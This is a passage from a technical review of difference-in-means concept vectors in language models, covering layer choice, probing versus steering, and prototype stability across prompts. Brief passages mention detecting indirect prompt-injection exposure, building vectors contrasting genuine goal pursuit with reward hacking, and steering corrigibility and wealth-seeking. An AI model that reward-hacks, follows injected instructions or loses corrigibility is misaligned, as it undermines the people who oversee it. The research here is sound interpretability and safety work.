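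The layer with the greatest separation is therefore not always the best place to intervene. Intervening deeper helped, and the end of a region had no special advantage. Some of the benefit of depth may come from the test, because a late intervention leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept. Intervening at a range of layers was not always better than intervening at one. When the region ended in the last 15% of the network, removing the direction at one layer worked better than removing it at three consecutive layers in 60 of 79 cases.

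### Early, middle and late layers

A range also needs a start and an end. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, divides Claude models into bands according to what the model is ready to put into words. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in an activation affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

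J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise. Between about layers 38 and 92, they contain coherent, often abstract words that persist from one token to the next. In the last few layers, they switch to the model's next word.

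The lists might fail to decode early layers, so the researchers also ran a test that doesn't use them. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", they replaced the country's starting vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38, it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them as the proportions changed.

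For a concept the model can report, these results support using a range of layers that starts after the first third and stops before the last few, where the activations mainly represent the next word. These boundaries are approximate because the transition is more gradual in some models. Reportable content also accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in activations, so a prototype may detect something in the early layers that the model could not report.

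Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, find that the effective way to alter a model's answer changes about two-thirds of the way through its layers. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 144 prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Three months from April is". At each layer, they computed the difference between the mean activations for two starting months and added it at the month's token. This changed the answer mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers. In the last third, adding a difference between two answers at the last token was effective instead.

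The starting month may remain at its own token after that point, so a prototype could still detect it there in later layers. But once attention has copied the month to the last token, changing the original has little effect on the answer. The boundary therefore shows when the model uses the information. A steering range that crosses the boundary may include layers where the vector no longer has an effect at the chosen token.

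The matrices J(ℓ) might also offer a better way to average over layers, though the idea is still untested. Multiplying each v(ℓ) by its J(ℓ) would give the vector's typical effect on the final layer, and a researcher could then average these effects. The average would describe what the concept leads the model to output, which may be narrower than the concept itself.

### Combining detectors

The best evidence for using many layers comes from detection. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on last-token activations at each layer, projected every text onto the resulting directions, and trained a final predictor to combine the projections into one score with learned weights. The table compares this method with the best single layer in Llama-3.1-8B, using linear regression at both stages. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed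 cases and false alarms.

| What the detector looks for | Measure | Best single layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up answers (HaluEval) | Accuracy | 92.0% | 92.9% |
| Made-up content in general replies (HaluEval) | Accuracy | 78.6% | 84.0% |
| Made-up content in text (FAVA) | Accuracy | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| Type of question likely to cause errors (HaluEval-Wild) | Accuracy | 68.6% | 63.7% |
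| Harmful requests (AgentHarm) | F1 | 0.783 | 0.798 |
| Toxic messages (ToxicChat) | F1 | 0.648 | 0.687 |
| Untrue answers (TruthGen) | F1 | 0.887 | 0.884 |

The last three tests also covered Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-2-9B. With those models included, using all layers did better in 10 of 13 comparisons. The biggest gain was for harmful requests in Llama-3.3-70B, from 0.669 to 0.825. The loss on HaluEval-Wild is uncertain because each test set had only 50 questions.

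How the layers are combined also matters. With recursive feature machines as the detectors at each layer, combining their outputs with a linear final stage beat the best single layer in seven of the nine comparisons on harm, toxicity and truth. Using a recursive feature machine as the final stage too beat it in only three. A flexible final stage can overfit the training set, which may outweigh the benefit of the extra layers.

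Combining neighbouring layers may add little. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) detects whether a model has read instructions that an attacker hid in its input. Joining three adjacent layers lowered a linear detector's mean score from 0.964 to 0.956, where 0.5 is chance. One reason may be that adjacent layers make similar errors. By the formula given earlier for averaging over tokens, averaging the readings of three layers lowers the error variance by only 7% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, compared with 47% if the correlation is 0.3. Joining three layers also triples the number of weights to learn. Layers further apart should have less similar errors, though the experiment did not test this.

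*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ranks layers by how well each performs alone, starts with the best, and adds the next only if it improves performance. This excludes useless layers and keeps the combination small, but the researcher has to select the layers using data kept separate from the final test.

None of these experiments shows that a combined score works equally well for plain averages. Beaglehole and colleagues trained their detectors on labels and did not test the difference in means as a detection method. A trained detector can ignore directions that vary for irrelevant reasons, whereas a prototype includes every difference between the two averages. Prototypes at different layers might therefore make more similar errors, so combining the prototypes would help less.

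### Averages over layers in sentence embeddings

Sentence embeddings are single vectors that represent whole texts for search and comparison. They are one of the few areas where researchers have tested averages of activations over layers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Embeddings*, averaged activations over tokens and layers in LLaMA-2 7B and Qwen-3 8B and tested the results on 14 tasks, including search, grouping and classification. They did the same with the value vectors from attention. The table shows mean scores across the tasks.

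| Layers averaged | Activations, LLaMA-2 | Activations, Qwen-3 | Value vectors, LLaMA-2 | Value vectors, Qwen-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.2 | 29.9 | 50.1 | 49.2 |
| Later half | 33.1 | 31.9 | 50.9 | 49.4 |
| Selected layers | 33.1 | 32.9 | 52.3 | 51.6 |

(The paper prints 32.4 for the later half in LLaMA-2, but its 14 task scores average 33.1.)

Averaging over all layers did worst in every column, so a wider range is not always better. Nor did a range always beat a single layer. In LLaMA-2, a weighted average over the tokens of the last layer alone scored 40.5, well above any average of activations over layers, but in Qwen-3 it scored only 28.0. The methods also weight tokens differently, so these scores don't show whether the weighting or the number of layers matters.

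Value vectors help test what an average over layers preserves. Each layer computes them with its own matrix, so there is no reason to expect a concept to have the same direction in two layers. Their averages still compare texts well, as the earlier calculation predicts when both vectors being compared are averaged in the same way. Layers also compute value vectors from rescaled activations, which removes one reason for later layers to dominate the average. Zhang and colleagues give a different explanation, that value vectors capture a sentence's meaning better than activations do. A researcher could test between these explanations by scaling each layer's activations to length one before averaging them.

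### Steering more layers also means steering harder

In steering experiments, a wider range of layers usually adds more to the model in total. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* added vectors at every second layer across roughly the middle half of each model, then narrowed the range. The narrowest range used 44% to 56% as many layers as the full range and produced 61% of its effect, while the intermediate range used 75% to 78% as many and produced 85%. Most of the wide range's advantage therefore came from adding more in total.

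Davarmanesh and colleagues found that steering all layers of Llama-3.1-8B worked best, but they did not hold the total steering strength fixed, so the advantage may have come from stronger steering overall. A fair test would tune the strength separately for the single layer and for the range, then compare how strongly the concept appears at the same level of damage to fluency. A range may well do better, since several small changes could disturb the model less than one large change, but this has not been shown.

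### Choosing layers without tuning on the test data

A 32-layer model has 528 possible ranges of consecutive layers. On 100 validation texts, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of four percentage points, so the best of the 528 ranges will look good partly by luck. The simplest protection is to fix the layers in advance as fractions of depth. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) used one fixed point 60% of the way through each model, at a normalisation step inside the layer. That point beat the final layer's residual stream in 21 of 24 tasks. *Telling FIBS* uses six fixed depths between 30% and 90%. Fractions carry over between models of different depths better than layer numbers do, since layer 24 is 86% of the way through a 28-layer model but 71% of the way through a 34-layer one.

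A researcher with enough labelled texts can choose from a short list of candidates on validation data. The split should keep related texts together. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026), which detects whether a document is relevant to a search query, puts all examples of a query in a given language on the same side of the split. For emotion stories, the equivalent is keeping all stories on a topic together. The paper selects its layer on validation data and reports the layer that did best on the test data only as a separate, retrospective result. Comparing the two results shows how much a better choice of layer could have improved performance.

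For detection, the evidence favours combining scores from several layers over using a single layer when the layers are spread out, their readings are on a common scale and the final stage is simple. A combined score also protects against choosing a poor layer when there are too few labelled texts to pick one reliably. One well-chosen layer is enough when the concept has a single clear peak or when the other layers would add only near-copies of it. A single layer is also better when a method needs exactly one vector, unless the cosines between the layers' vectors are high enough to justify averaging them after scaling each to unit length. Averaging the raw concept vectors is hard to justify because the result mostly reflects the longest ones.

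No published experiment cited here compares all four procedures using plain averages on the same texts. Such an experiment would take little compute, since one pass through the model provides the activations at every layer. The researcher would build a difference in means at each layer, then compare the best validated layer, both kinds of average, a layer set and a combined score. The comparison would use new texts for detection and matched levels of damage for steering. Including both concepts with one separation peak and concepts with several would show whether a range of layers helps most for those with several, as the view that concepts form over many layers implies.

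## Whether one averaged vector is an adequate summary of a concept

Averaging is only one way to turn activations from the chosen tokens and layers into a direction. Other methods often detect a concept better, and some researchers doubt that any single vector can represent one. Averaging is practical because it needs few examples and has no settings to tune. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, a difference in means requires 8,192 estimates. A method that also accounts for how the coordinates vary together requires about 8.4 million more, and most studies have at most a few thousand texts.

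The average also has a mathematical justification for steering. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, consider pairs of texts with and without a concept. Write D for the difference between the two activations in a pair, and d for the average of D over all pairs. If a researcher adds the same vector v to every activation from a text without the concept, the average squared distance to its partner is

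average of |D − v|² = average of |D − d|² + |d − v|²

The last term vanishes when v = d, so no other single shift brings the pairs closer together. The term before it is variation between pairs, which no single shift can remove. The result weights every direction in activation space equally, though the model's output may respond far more to some than to others. It also covers only texts that lack the concept, whereas researchers steer models on prompts of all kinds.

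### Three other ways to fit a direction

Some methods, such as that of Zou and colleagues, use the first principal component of the differences instead of their average. This component may not point in the direction of the concept. For example, if four pairs have differences (1, 3), (1, −3), (1, 1) and (1, −1), their average is (1, 0). The differences vary only in the second coordinate, so the first principal component is (0, 1), at right angles to the average. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the researcher has to decide which of its two directions represents the concept.

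A logistic classifier computes the probability that a text contains the concept as

1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. The vector w then serves as the concept's direction. If w and b start at zero and the two groups are equal in size, the first step of training moves w along (μ₊ − μ₋)/4, which is the direction of the difference in means. Later steps can move it away, and Im and Li warn that this is more likely with few examples.

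The Fisher discriminant multiplies the difference in means by an inverse covariance matrix:

w = Σ⁻¹d

The matrix Σ describes how much each coordinate varies within the two groups and how the coordinates vary together. The vector w is the direction with the largest gap between the groups relative to the spread within them.

Im and Li compared most of these methods by steering a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model towards seven behaviours, such as refusal and wealth-seeking. On multiple-choice questions, the model chose the answer that matched the behaviour 75% of the time on average with the difference in means, 57% with a classifier's vector and 53% with the first principal component of the differences. In free-form answers, the classifier's vector did better for three of the seven behaviours.

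Vector length may explain part of the gap. When Im and Li plotted activations for one behaviour, the classifier's vector pointed in a similar direction to the difference in means but was much shorter. They multiplied the classifier's vector by at most 3. On questions where the model already preferred the matching answer, the longer difference-in-means vector lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points, while the classifier's vector raised it by 1 to 12 points.

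### How correlated noise tilts the discriminant

Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates. The first responds to fear and also to sentence length, and the second responds only to sentence length. Frightened texts average 2 more than neutral ones on the first coordinate and the same on the second, so d = (2, 0). Within each group, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The matrix Σ then has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), its inverse has rows (2.78, −2.22) and (−2.22, 2.78), and

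Σ⁻¹d = (5.56, −4.44)

which points the same way as (1, −0.8). The second coordinate contains no information about fear, but it helps to predict the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate cancels most of that noise, reducing the variance from 1 to 0.36 while leaving the gap of 2 intact.

The same tilt is a drawback for steering. Adding the discriminant to an activation moves it towards fear but also changes its coordinate for sentence length. Adding a discriminant of length 1 moves the activation by only 0.78 along the coordinate that distinguishes frightened texts.

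With fewer texts than coordinates, Σ has no inverse. The usual remedy adds a constant λ to every variance:

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹d

Here I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, the direction turns back towards the difference in means. The table shows this for the example, with detection measured by AUROC, the probability that a random frightened text scores higher than a random neutral one.

| λ | Direction | Angle from difference in means | AUROC |
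|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.8) | 39° | 0.99 |
| 1 | (1, −0.4) | 22° | 0.98 |
| 10 | (1, −0.07) | 4° | 0.93 |
| Very large | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.92 |

### The best detector is not the best steering vector

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (November 2026), Sadeghi and Becker measured detection and steering along this whole family of directions. They used last-token activations from a little before the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. The concepts were truthfulness, from answers to TruthfulQA questions, and sentiment, from 2,000 Yelp reviews. They tested the difference in means itself and 13 values of λ, expressed as multiples of τ, the average variance per coordinate within the groups.

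A direction can appear to steer well just because it disturbs the model more. To control for this, the researchers measured how much each intervention changed next-word predictions on 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. If p(v) is the probability of token v without steering and p′(v) its probability with steering, the side effect is

K = average over sentences of the sum over v of p(v)·log(p(v) / p′(v))

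For each model and concept, the comparison used the same small value of K for all directions, between 0.0013 and 0.0028. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in how far the model favoured the true answer over the most likely false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive versus negative words after "Overall, the experience was".

Detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering was best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, where the direction is much closer to the difference in means. Each range in the table covers the directions within one standard error of the best. The last two columns give the steering effect at λ = τ as a share of the effect of the difference in means.

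| Concept and model | Detects best at | Steers best at | Effect at τ, main test | Effect at τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

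In the main sentiment test, the researchers built directions from the first 120 words of a review but steered prompts containing only the first 24. A direction between the two extremes steered 27% to 56% better than the difference in means on new reviews. To check whether this advantage came from using different texts for the two tasks, they ran a matched test in which they built the directions from the steering prompts themselves. The advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The 1.30 for Gemma is also less impressive than it looks, because the matched prompts cut the effect of the difference in means to a third.

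The gap between detection and steering held in all six combinations with matched texts, and in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. It was less clear for a third concept, whether the model could answer a factual question, where adding the detection direction made Qwen and Gemma abstain from uncertain wrong answers about as often as adding the difference in means did.

Sadeghi and Becker tested the simple explanation that the model responds only to the part of a push that lies along the difference in means. The directions that detect best have a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference in means, and the limit on side effects allows pushes along them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large, so the explanation predicts that they steer less. The predicted steering curves correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 to 1.00. The prediction underestimated the effects in Gemma, where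 the difference in means has a large component that helps with neither detection nor steering. A prototype can therefore steer well even if much of it is useless.

Detectors may also rely on directions that later layers mostly ignore. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, calculated how a small change v in an activation affects the total probability of words that express a concept. To a first approximation, the change in probability is

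σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Here J converts the change in activation into changes in the scores of possible next tokens, and r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The three factors are how much the direction changes the scores, how much room the context leaves for the concept's words, and whether the changes favour those words. A low value of the first factor cut the effect of steering by 84%, and a low value of the second cut it by 95%.

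Across four models, the output was effectively sensitive to only 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the dimensions. Differences in means moved the output 26% more than classifier directions of the same length. When Shafran and Geva confined the classifiers to the 128 most influential directions, steering scores rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The restricted classifiers often steered about as well as the difference in means, so the plain average already provided most of the steering benefit of the extra training.

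### Vectors that detect a concept and suppress it

The third factor in that product can be negative, in which case adding a vector would reduce the concept it represents. Torop, Masoomi and Dy reported such vectors in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (August 2026). They computed difference-in-means vectors from the outputs of individual attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, for five concepts including truthfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Some of these vectors detected their concept very well but consistently reduced it when added. In one Qwen head, the vector for wealth-seeking had an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model favour wealth-seeking answers less.

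An attention head could be most active when a concept is present and still reduce that concept's influence on the rest of the model. Similarly, a running air conditioner is good evidence that a room is hot, but turning it up cools the room.

To see what happens inside the model, Torop and colleagues steered one head and measured later heads that also detect the concept. For each later head, they projected the change in its output onto its own concept vector, then divided the average by the normal spread of that head's projections:

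response = average change in projection / standard deviation of the projection

Adding an ordinary vector shifted the later heads as if the concept were present, while adding an inverted one tended to shift them as if it were absent. The shift appeared at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. The sign of the response, averaged over later heads, correctly classified 81% of 90 vectors as ordinary or inverted. The researchers treat the pattern as a diagnostic rather than an explanation, since it doesn't show why the later heads respond in opposite ways.

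The diagnosis is useful in practice. Inference-time intervention, an established method, pushes the attention heads that best detect a concept all the same way. Torop and colleagues reversed the push for heads with a negative response, which improved results in 27 of 30 tests. When used to make Gemma's answers less truthful, the original method instead raised their truthfulness score from 0.71 to 0.75. With the reversals, the score fell to 0.65.

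The researchers deliberately picked three inverted vectors for each model and concept, so the 90 vectors don't show how common inversion is. The experiments also used single attention heads, while most prototypes come from the residual stream, where the outputs of all heads are added. Inverted prototypes may be rarer there. However common inversion is, a high detection score doesn't establish which sign to use for steering.

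### Concepts with more than one direction

All of these methods produce one vector per concept. Suppose that fear shifts activations in one direction in texts about running away, and equally far in a perpendicular direction in texts about freezing. The average over equal numbers of each kind of text has a cosine of 0.71 with each direction, as in the earlier example with two layers. It can detect both kinds of text, with some loss of signal, but cannot distinguish them, and steering with it adds a mixture of the two directions.

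Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, made an early proposal to replace the single vector with a distribution. For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "town", they had GPT-4o write 5,000 texts about the concept and 5,000 without it. They trained a logistic classifier on 1,000 random texts of each kind and repeated this 1,000 times with new draws. They then fitted a Gaussian distribution to the resulting vectors, treating every coordinate as independent, and sampled new vectors from near its centre. The trained vectors had cosines of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 with one another, and the sampled ones had cosines above 0.93. The sampled vectors detected the concepts about as accurately as the trained ones, and sometimes better.

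The spread among the classifiers' vectors is weak evidence that a concept has many directions. Each classifier was trained on a different random sample from the same pool of texts, so the vectors would differ even if the concept had only one direction, and larger samples would bring them closer together. Applying the same procedure to a difference in means would give error bars around the prototype, and the average over many samples would approach the prototype computed from the whole pool.

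The steering test likewise does not show that a distribution works better than a single direction. To make Llama-2-7B write more joyful film reviews, Zhao and colleagues averaged the sampled vectors and added the result, so they too steered with a single vector. Its best joyfulness rating was 2.98, compared with 3.02 for one classifier trained on all the data and 1.80 for the difference in means. The difference in means did worse on this task, in contrast to most of Im and Li's results.

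Later work has examined variation in the text being steered. Shafran and Geva find that the most effective direction for a concept depends on the context. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), Gao, Zhang and colleagues attribute uneven steering to overlap between concepts.

### Signals in a small share of tokens

A concept may also have one direction that appears clearly at only a few tokens. In *SuperActivators*, Goldberg, Kim and colleagues (2025) scored each token by its dot product with a concept vector. Many tokens in passages labelled as joyful, for example, scored no higher than tokens from texts without joy. Only the highest-scoring tokens were clearly distinguishable from those in texts without the concept, but most texts with the concept contained at least one.

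The researchers used this to build a detector. They set a threshold so that only a share δ of the tokens labelled with the concept exceeded it, and counted the concept as present in a text if any token exceeded the threshold. For LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision with classifier directions, the best value of δ was usually about 5% to 10%, although it was about 40% for one sarcasm dataset. The table compares F1 scores on text, and every column uses the same kind of concept vector.

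| Dataset | Last token | Mean over tokens | One random token | Highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Augmented iSarcasm | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Augmented GoEmotions | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.46 |

The largest gain over the best alternative was 0.14, on two image datasets. The largest gain on text was 0.13, for sarcasm, where the best alternative was a vector for the whole text. The pattern generally held for other models and other kinds of vector, including averages.

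Scoring a text by its highest-scoring token avoids much of the dilution that averaging causes. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the concept raises the scores of three tokens by 4. The average score rises by only 0.12, while its noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. With a threshold halfway between the mean scores of texts with and without the concept, averaging misclassifies 27% of texts. Flagging any text with a token above 3.5 misses 3% of texts with the concept and wrongly flags 2% of texts without it.

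Taking the highest score works well only if irrelevant tokens rarely score that high. Sadeghi and Becker fitted directions to last tokens and then applied them to every token. Keeping the highest score lowered AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10 in all six of their comparisons. A direction fitted at one position may respond to unrelated features at others, so the choice of scoring rule depends on how the researcher built the vector. Hollowell also found that many emotion vectors peak on tokens without emotional content, which is another reason to be cautious about using the highest score.

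Goldberg and colleagues changed how they combined the scores but not the vectors, so their detection results do not show that averaging produces bad prototypes. Averaging over many texts can make up for a weak signal when the other tokens add only random noise, but it does not remove a small, consistent difference at every token, such as a difference in vocabulary. This difference could be perpendicular to the concept's signal and a twentieth as strong. If only 5% of tokens carry the concept, the two then contribute equally to the average, and the prototype's cosine with the concept falls to 0.71.

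A more selective average may help. To locate the words that express a concept in a text, Goldberg and colleagues replaced the general concept vector with the average activation of that text's highest-scoring tokens. For sarcasm in Gemma-2-9B, this raised the F1 score against human labels from 0.76 to 0.89 with one common attribution method, and the score also rose with every other method they tried.

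### Testing whether a prototype is good enough

The usual reply to these objections is that a vector can be useful without fully describing a concept. The difference-in-means vector for truthfulness steers well but detects truthfulness poorly, and a researcher who only wants more truthful answers can accept that. But by the same reasoning, good steering doesn't justify using the vector to measure the concept, and accurate detection doesn't show that the model uses the direction.

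For detection, researchers should compare the prototype with a discriminant or classifier fitted to the same activations, testing both on new texts. If the prototype performs nearly as well, the information it discards matters little for this purpose. The test texts should include each of the concept's main forms, with a separate score for each, because a good overall score can hide a failure on one form, such as fear expressed as freezing. For a concept that appears in brief passages, researchers should also compare the mean token score with the highest token score.

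A prototype used for steering should steer better than a random vector and other fitted directions when side effects are held equal. Adding it should move the model in the intended direction, and subtracting it should do the reverse. The test should include prompts where the model already shows the concept, because Im and Li found that steering can do harm there.

A claim that the prototype describes the whole concept needs much more. With paired texts, a researcher can calculate the share of the differences that the average accounts for:

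|d|² / average of |D|²

This is 1 if every pair differs in exactly the same way, and 1/6 in the earlier example with four pairs. A low value is ambiguous, because pairs also differ in ways unrelated to the concept. A stricter test removes the prototype's direction from the activations and trains a new classifier on what is left. If the classifier detects the concept in new texts with different topics and wording, the prototype has probably missed part of the concept.

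Researchers also need to decide in advance how large a shortfall they will accept. Sadeghi and Becker required another direction to steer at least 10% better than the difference in means on new data. For truthfulness, the largest gain in their main test was 9.6%. By that standard, the difference in means was adequate for steering these three models towards true answers at the chosen layers, but not for detecting truth, where another direction in the same family did much better.

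## How stable prototypes are when the prompts change

Rebuilding a prototype from new texts gives a slightly different vector because of sampling noise, which averaging over more texts reduces. The vector may change much more if the new prompts also use a different template, meaning the wording and layout that all the prompts share. Adding more texts in the same template cannot remove the template's effect. If two vectors for fear have a low cosine similarity, they might therefore have been built from too few texts, or from prompts that bring out different things.

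### How many examples a stable vector needs

As before, D is the difference between the activations with and without the concept in one example. Here d is the average of D over an unlimited supply of examples in one template, which serves as the true vector for that template. If V is the total variance of D (the sum of the variances of its coordinates), the noise ratio is

R = V / |d|²

The average over n examples equals d plus noise with a squared length of about V/n. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the noise is nearly at right angles to d. By Pythagoras, the estimate then has length |d|·√(1 + R/n), and its cosine with the true vector is about

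1 / √(1 + R/n)

Two estimates from separate sets of n examples have noise at right angles to each other as well. Their dot product is about |d|², so their cosine with each other is about

1 / (1 + R/n)

With R = 9 and n = 100, an estimate has a cosine of 0.96 with the true prototype, and two estimates have a cosine of 0.92 with each other. The second cosine is always the square of the first, so it is lower. The table shows the agreement between two estimates.

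| R | 10 examples each | 100 examples each | 250 examples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 15 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

These formulas assume the examples are independent. A hundred stories on five topics contain much less independent information than a hundred stories on a hundred topics. The formulas also assume the noise is spread over many dimensions. If a few outlier coordinates dominate, the cosines vary more from one sample to the next.

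In *From Stories to Features* (2026), Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues had language models write 1,000 stories for each side of 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking. They then built difference-in-means vectors from separate samples of the stories. Two vectors built from 8 stories per side had a median cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. With 128 stories per side, the median was 0.91 to 0.93. An R between 9 and 13 fits both results, but it predicts a cosine of about 0.98 for two halves of the full set, where the measured value was 0.994 to 0.995. One possible reason is that large halves contain nearly the same mix of languages, genres and settings, so variation from these sources cancels better than it does between small samples.

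Vectors built from only 8 stories per side separated new stories with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93, but two such vectors pointed in quite different directions. A prototype that detects its concept well may therefore still be far from the direction it would settle on with more stories.

### Why two reliable vectors can disagree

Suppose that the average difference under template A approaches c + a, where c is common to all templates and a is specific to this one. Under template B it approaches c + b. If c, a and b are at right angles, and a and b are each twice as long as c, the cosine between the two vectors is

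|c|² / (|c|² + 4|c|²) = 0.2

With 10,000 examples per template, the researcher would measure this 0.2 very precisely. Two halves of the data from either template would agree almost perfectly.

Constant offsets cancel in a difference in means, so the specific parts a and b arise only when the template changes how the concept appears in the activations. For example, if every prompt ends in a yes-or-no question, fear may appear partly as a tendency to answer "yes".

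Using more templates can help where more examples cannot. If Q is the squared length of a typical specific part divided by |c|², the average of k templates' vectors has a cosine with c of about

1 / √(1 + Q/k)

In the example Q is 4, so the cosine is 0.45 with one template and 0.80 with seven. The cosine rises this much only if the template-specific parts are unrelated. Seven multiple-choice templates would all include whatever the multiple-choice format adds, so averaging them would not remove it.

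### Seven prompt types for the same behaviour

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, that steering with the same vector can have very different effects on different prompts. They built difference-in-means vectors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat from 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a behaviour or attitude. In several sets, steering pushed the model away from the intended answer on almost half the questions.

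Some of this variation came from the answer labels. One vector worked better when the matching answer was labeled B, and another when it was labeled A, even though the training questions used each label equally often for the matching answer. Balancing the labels removes their effect from the average, but the model's response to the vector can still depend on them.

Tan and colleagues also applied the vectors to prompts with an added instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the original prompts were mostly easy to steer with the changed ones, with rank correlations of 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen, but the effects were smaller on average. Vectors tended to carry over better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem because steering is usually meant to make a model do something it otherwise would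 not.

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) changed the prompts used to build the steering vectors and kept the test prompts the same. The thesis covers 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using activations from layer 13. Each prompt could include a prefilled answer, an instruction for or against the behaviour, and five solved examples. It needed at least one of these, because otherwise the prompts with and without the behaviour would be identical. That leaves 2³ − 1 = 7 prompt types.

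To measure noise, Braun used prompts with only the answer filled in. For each behaviour, he compared vectors from random subsets of the 500 pairs with the vector from all 500. For most behaviours, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These figures are slightly too favourable because each subset is part of the full set. With R = 15, for instance, a subset of 100 would have a cosine of 0.95 with the full set but only 0.93 with the true vector.

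*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that two vectors from the same prompt type have a cosine above 0.99 when each is built from 200 to 500 pairs. Vectors from different prompt types, built from 250 pairs each, were much less similar.

| Prompt types compared | Range of cosines |
|---|---|
| Answer filled in, plus an instruction, examples or both | 0.61 to 0.86 |
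| All types with the answer filled in | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| All types without it | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| All seven types | 0.07 to 0.86 |

Noise cannot explain these differences, because even with R = 15 it would lower a cosine of 1 only to 0.94. The lowest value, 0.07, must come from comparing a type that has the answer filled in with one that does not. Braun reads the first kind at the answer and the second at the end of the question, so token position causes some of the gap. But Braun reads all the types without an answer at the last token of the prompt, and their cosines with one another still did not exceed 0.44, so the content of the prompt also matters.

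The vectors pointed in different directions but had similar average effects. Every type made the intended answers more likely on average, and none was clearly the best. Each type also made the intended answer less likely on some test questions, from 29% to 43% of them depending on the type. The same behaviours tended to be easy to steer whichever type was used, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of types. Braun concludes that unreliable steering comes mainly from how the model represents a behaviour, and that better prompts cannot fix it.

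However, vectors with the same average effect are not interchangeable, because their effects on individual questions can differ. Across individual questions, the correlations between types were mixed. The vector from five solved examples alone correlated negatively with many of the others, so it tended to work better on questions where they worked worse.

### Agreement among examples

Braun found that the mean cosine between a behaviour's individual training differences D and their average helps predict how well steering works. Behaviours with a higher mean cosine had larger steering effects and fewer questions moved the wrong way. This is a correlation across behaviours, and Braun notes that a third factor could cause both the higher cosine and the better steering.

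The predictor is closely related to R. In many dimensions, a single difference has a cosine of about 1/√(1 + R) with the true vector and is about √(1 + R) times as long. Individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the behaviours easiest to steer, which implies an R of about 3, and more than four times as long for the hardest, which implies an R above 15. A high R slows convergence, and even a converged vector shifts activations in the same direction for every question.

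Agreement predicts which behaviours a vector can steer, but it is a poor guide to which template to use. For most behaviours, templates with an instruction and no filled-in answer gave vectors with a cosine above 0.95 to the final vector after only ten pairs, but these templates steered no better than the others. If the same two instructions come before every question, all the differences include the contrast between those instructions, so they agree closely whether or not that contrast captures the behaviour.

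### Evidence from newer models

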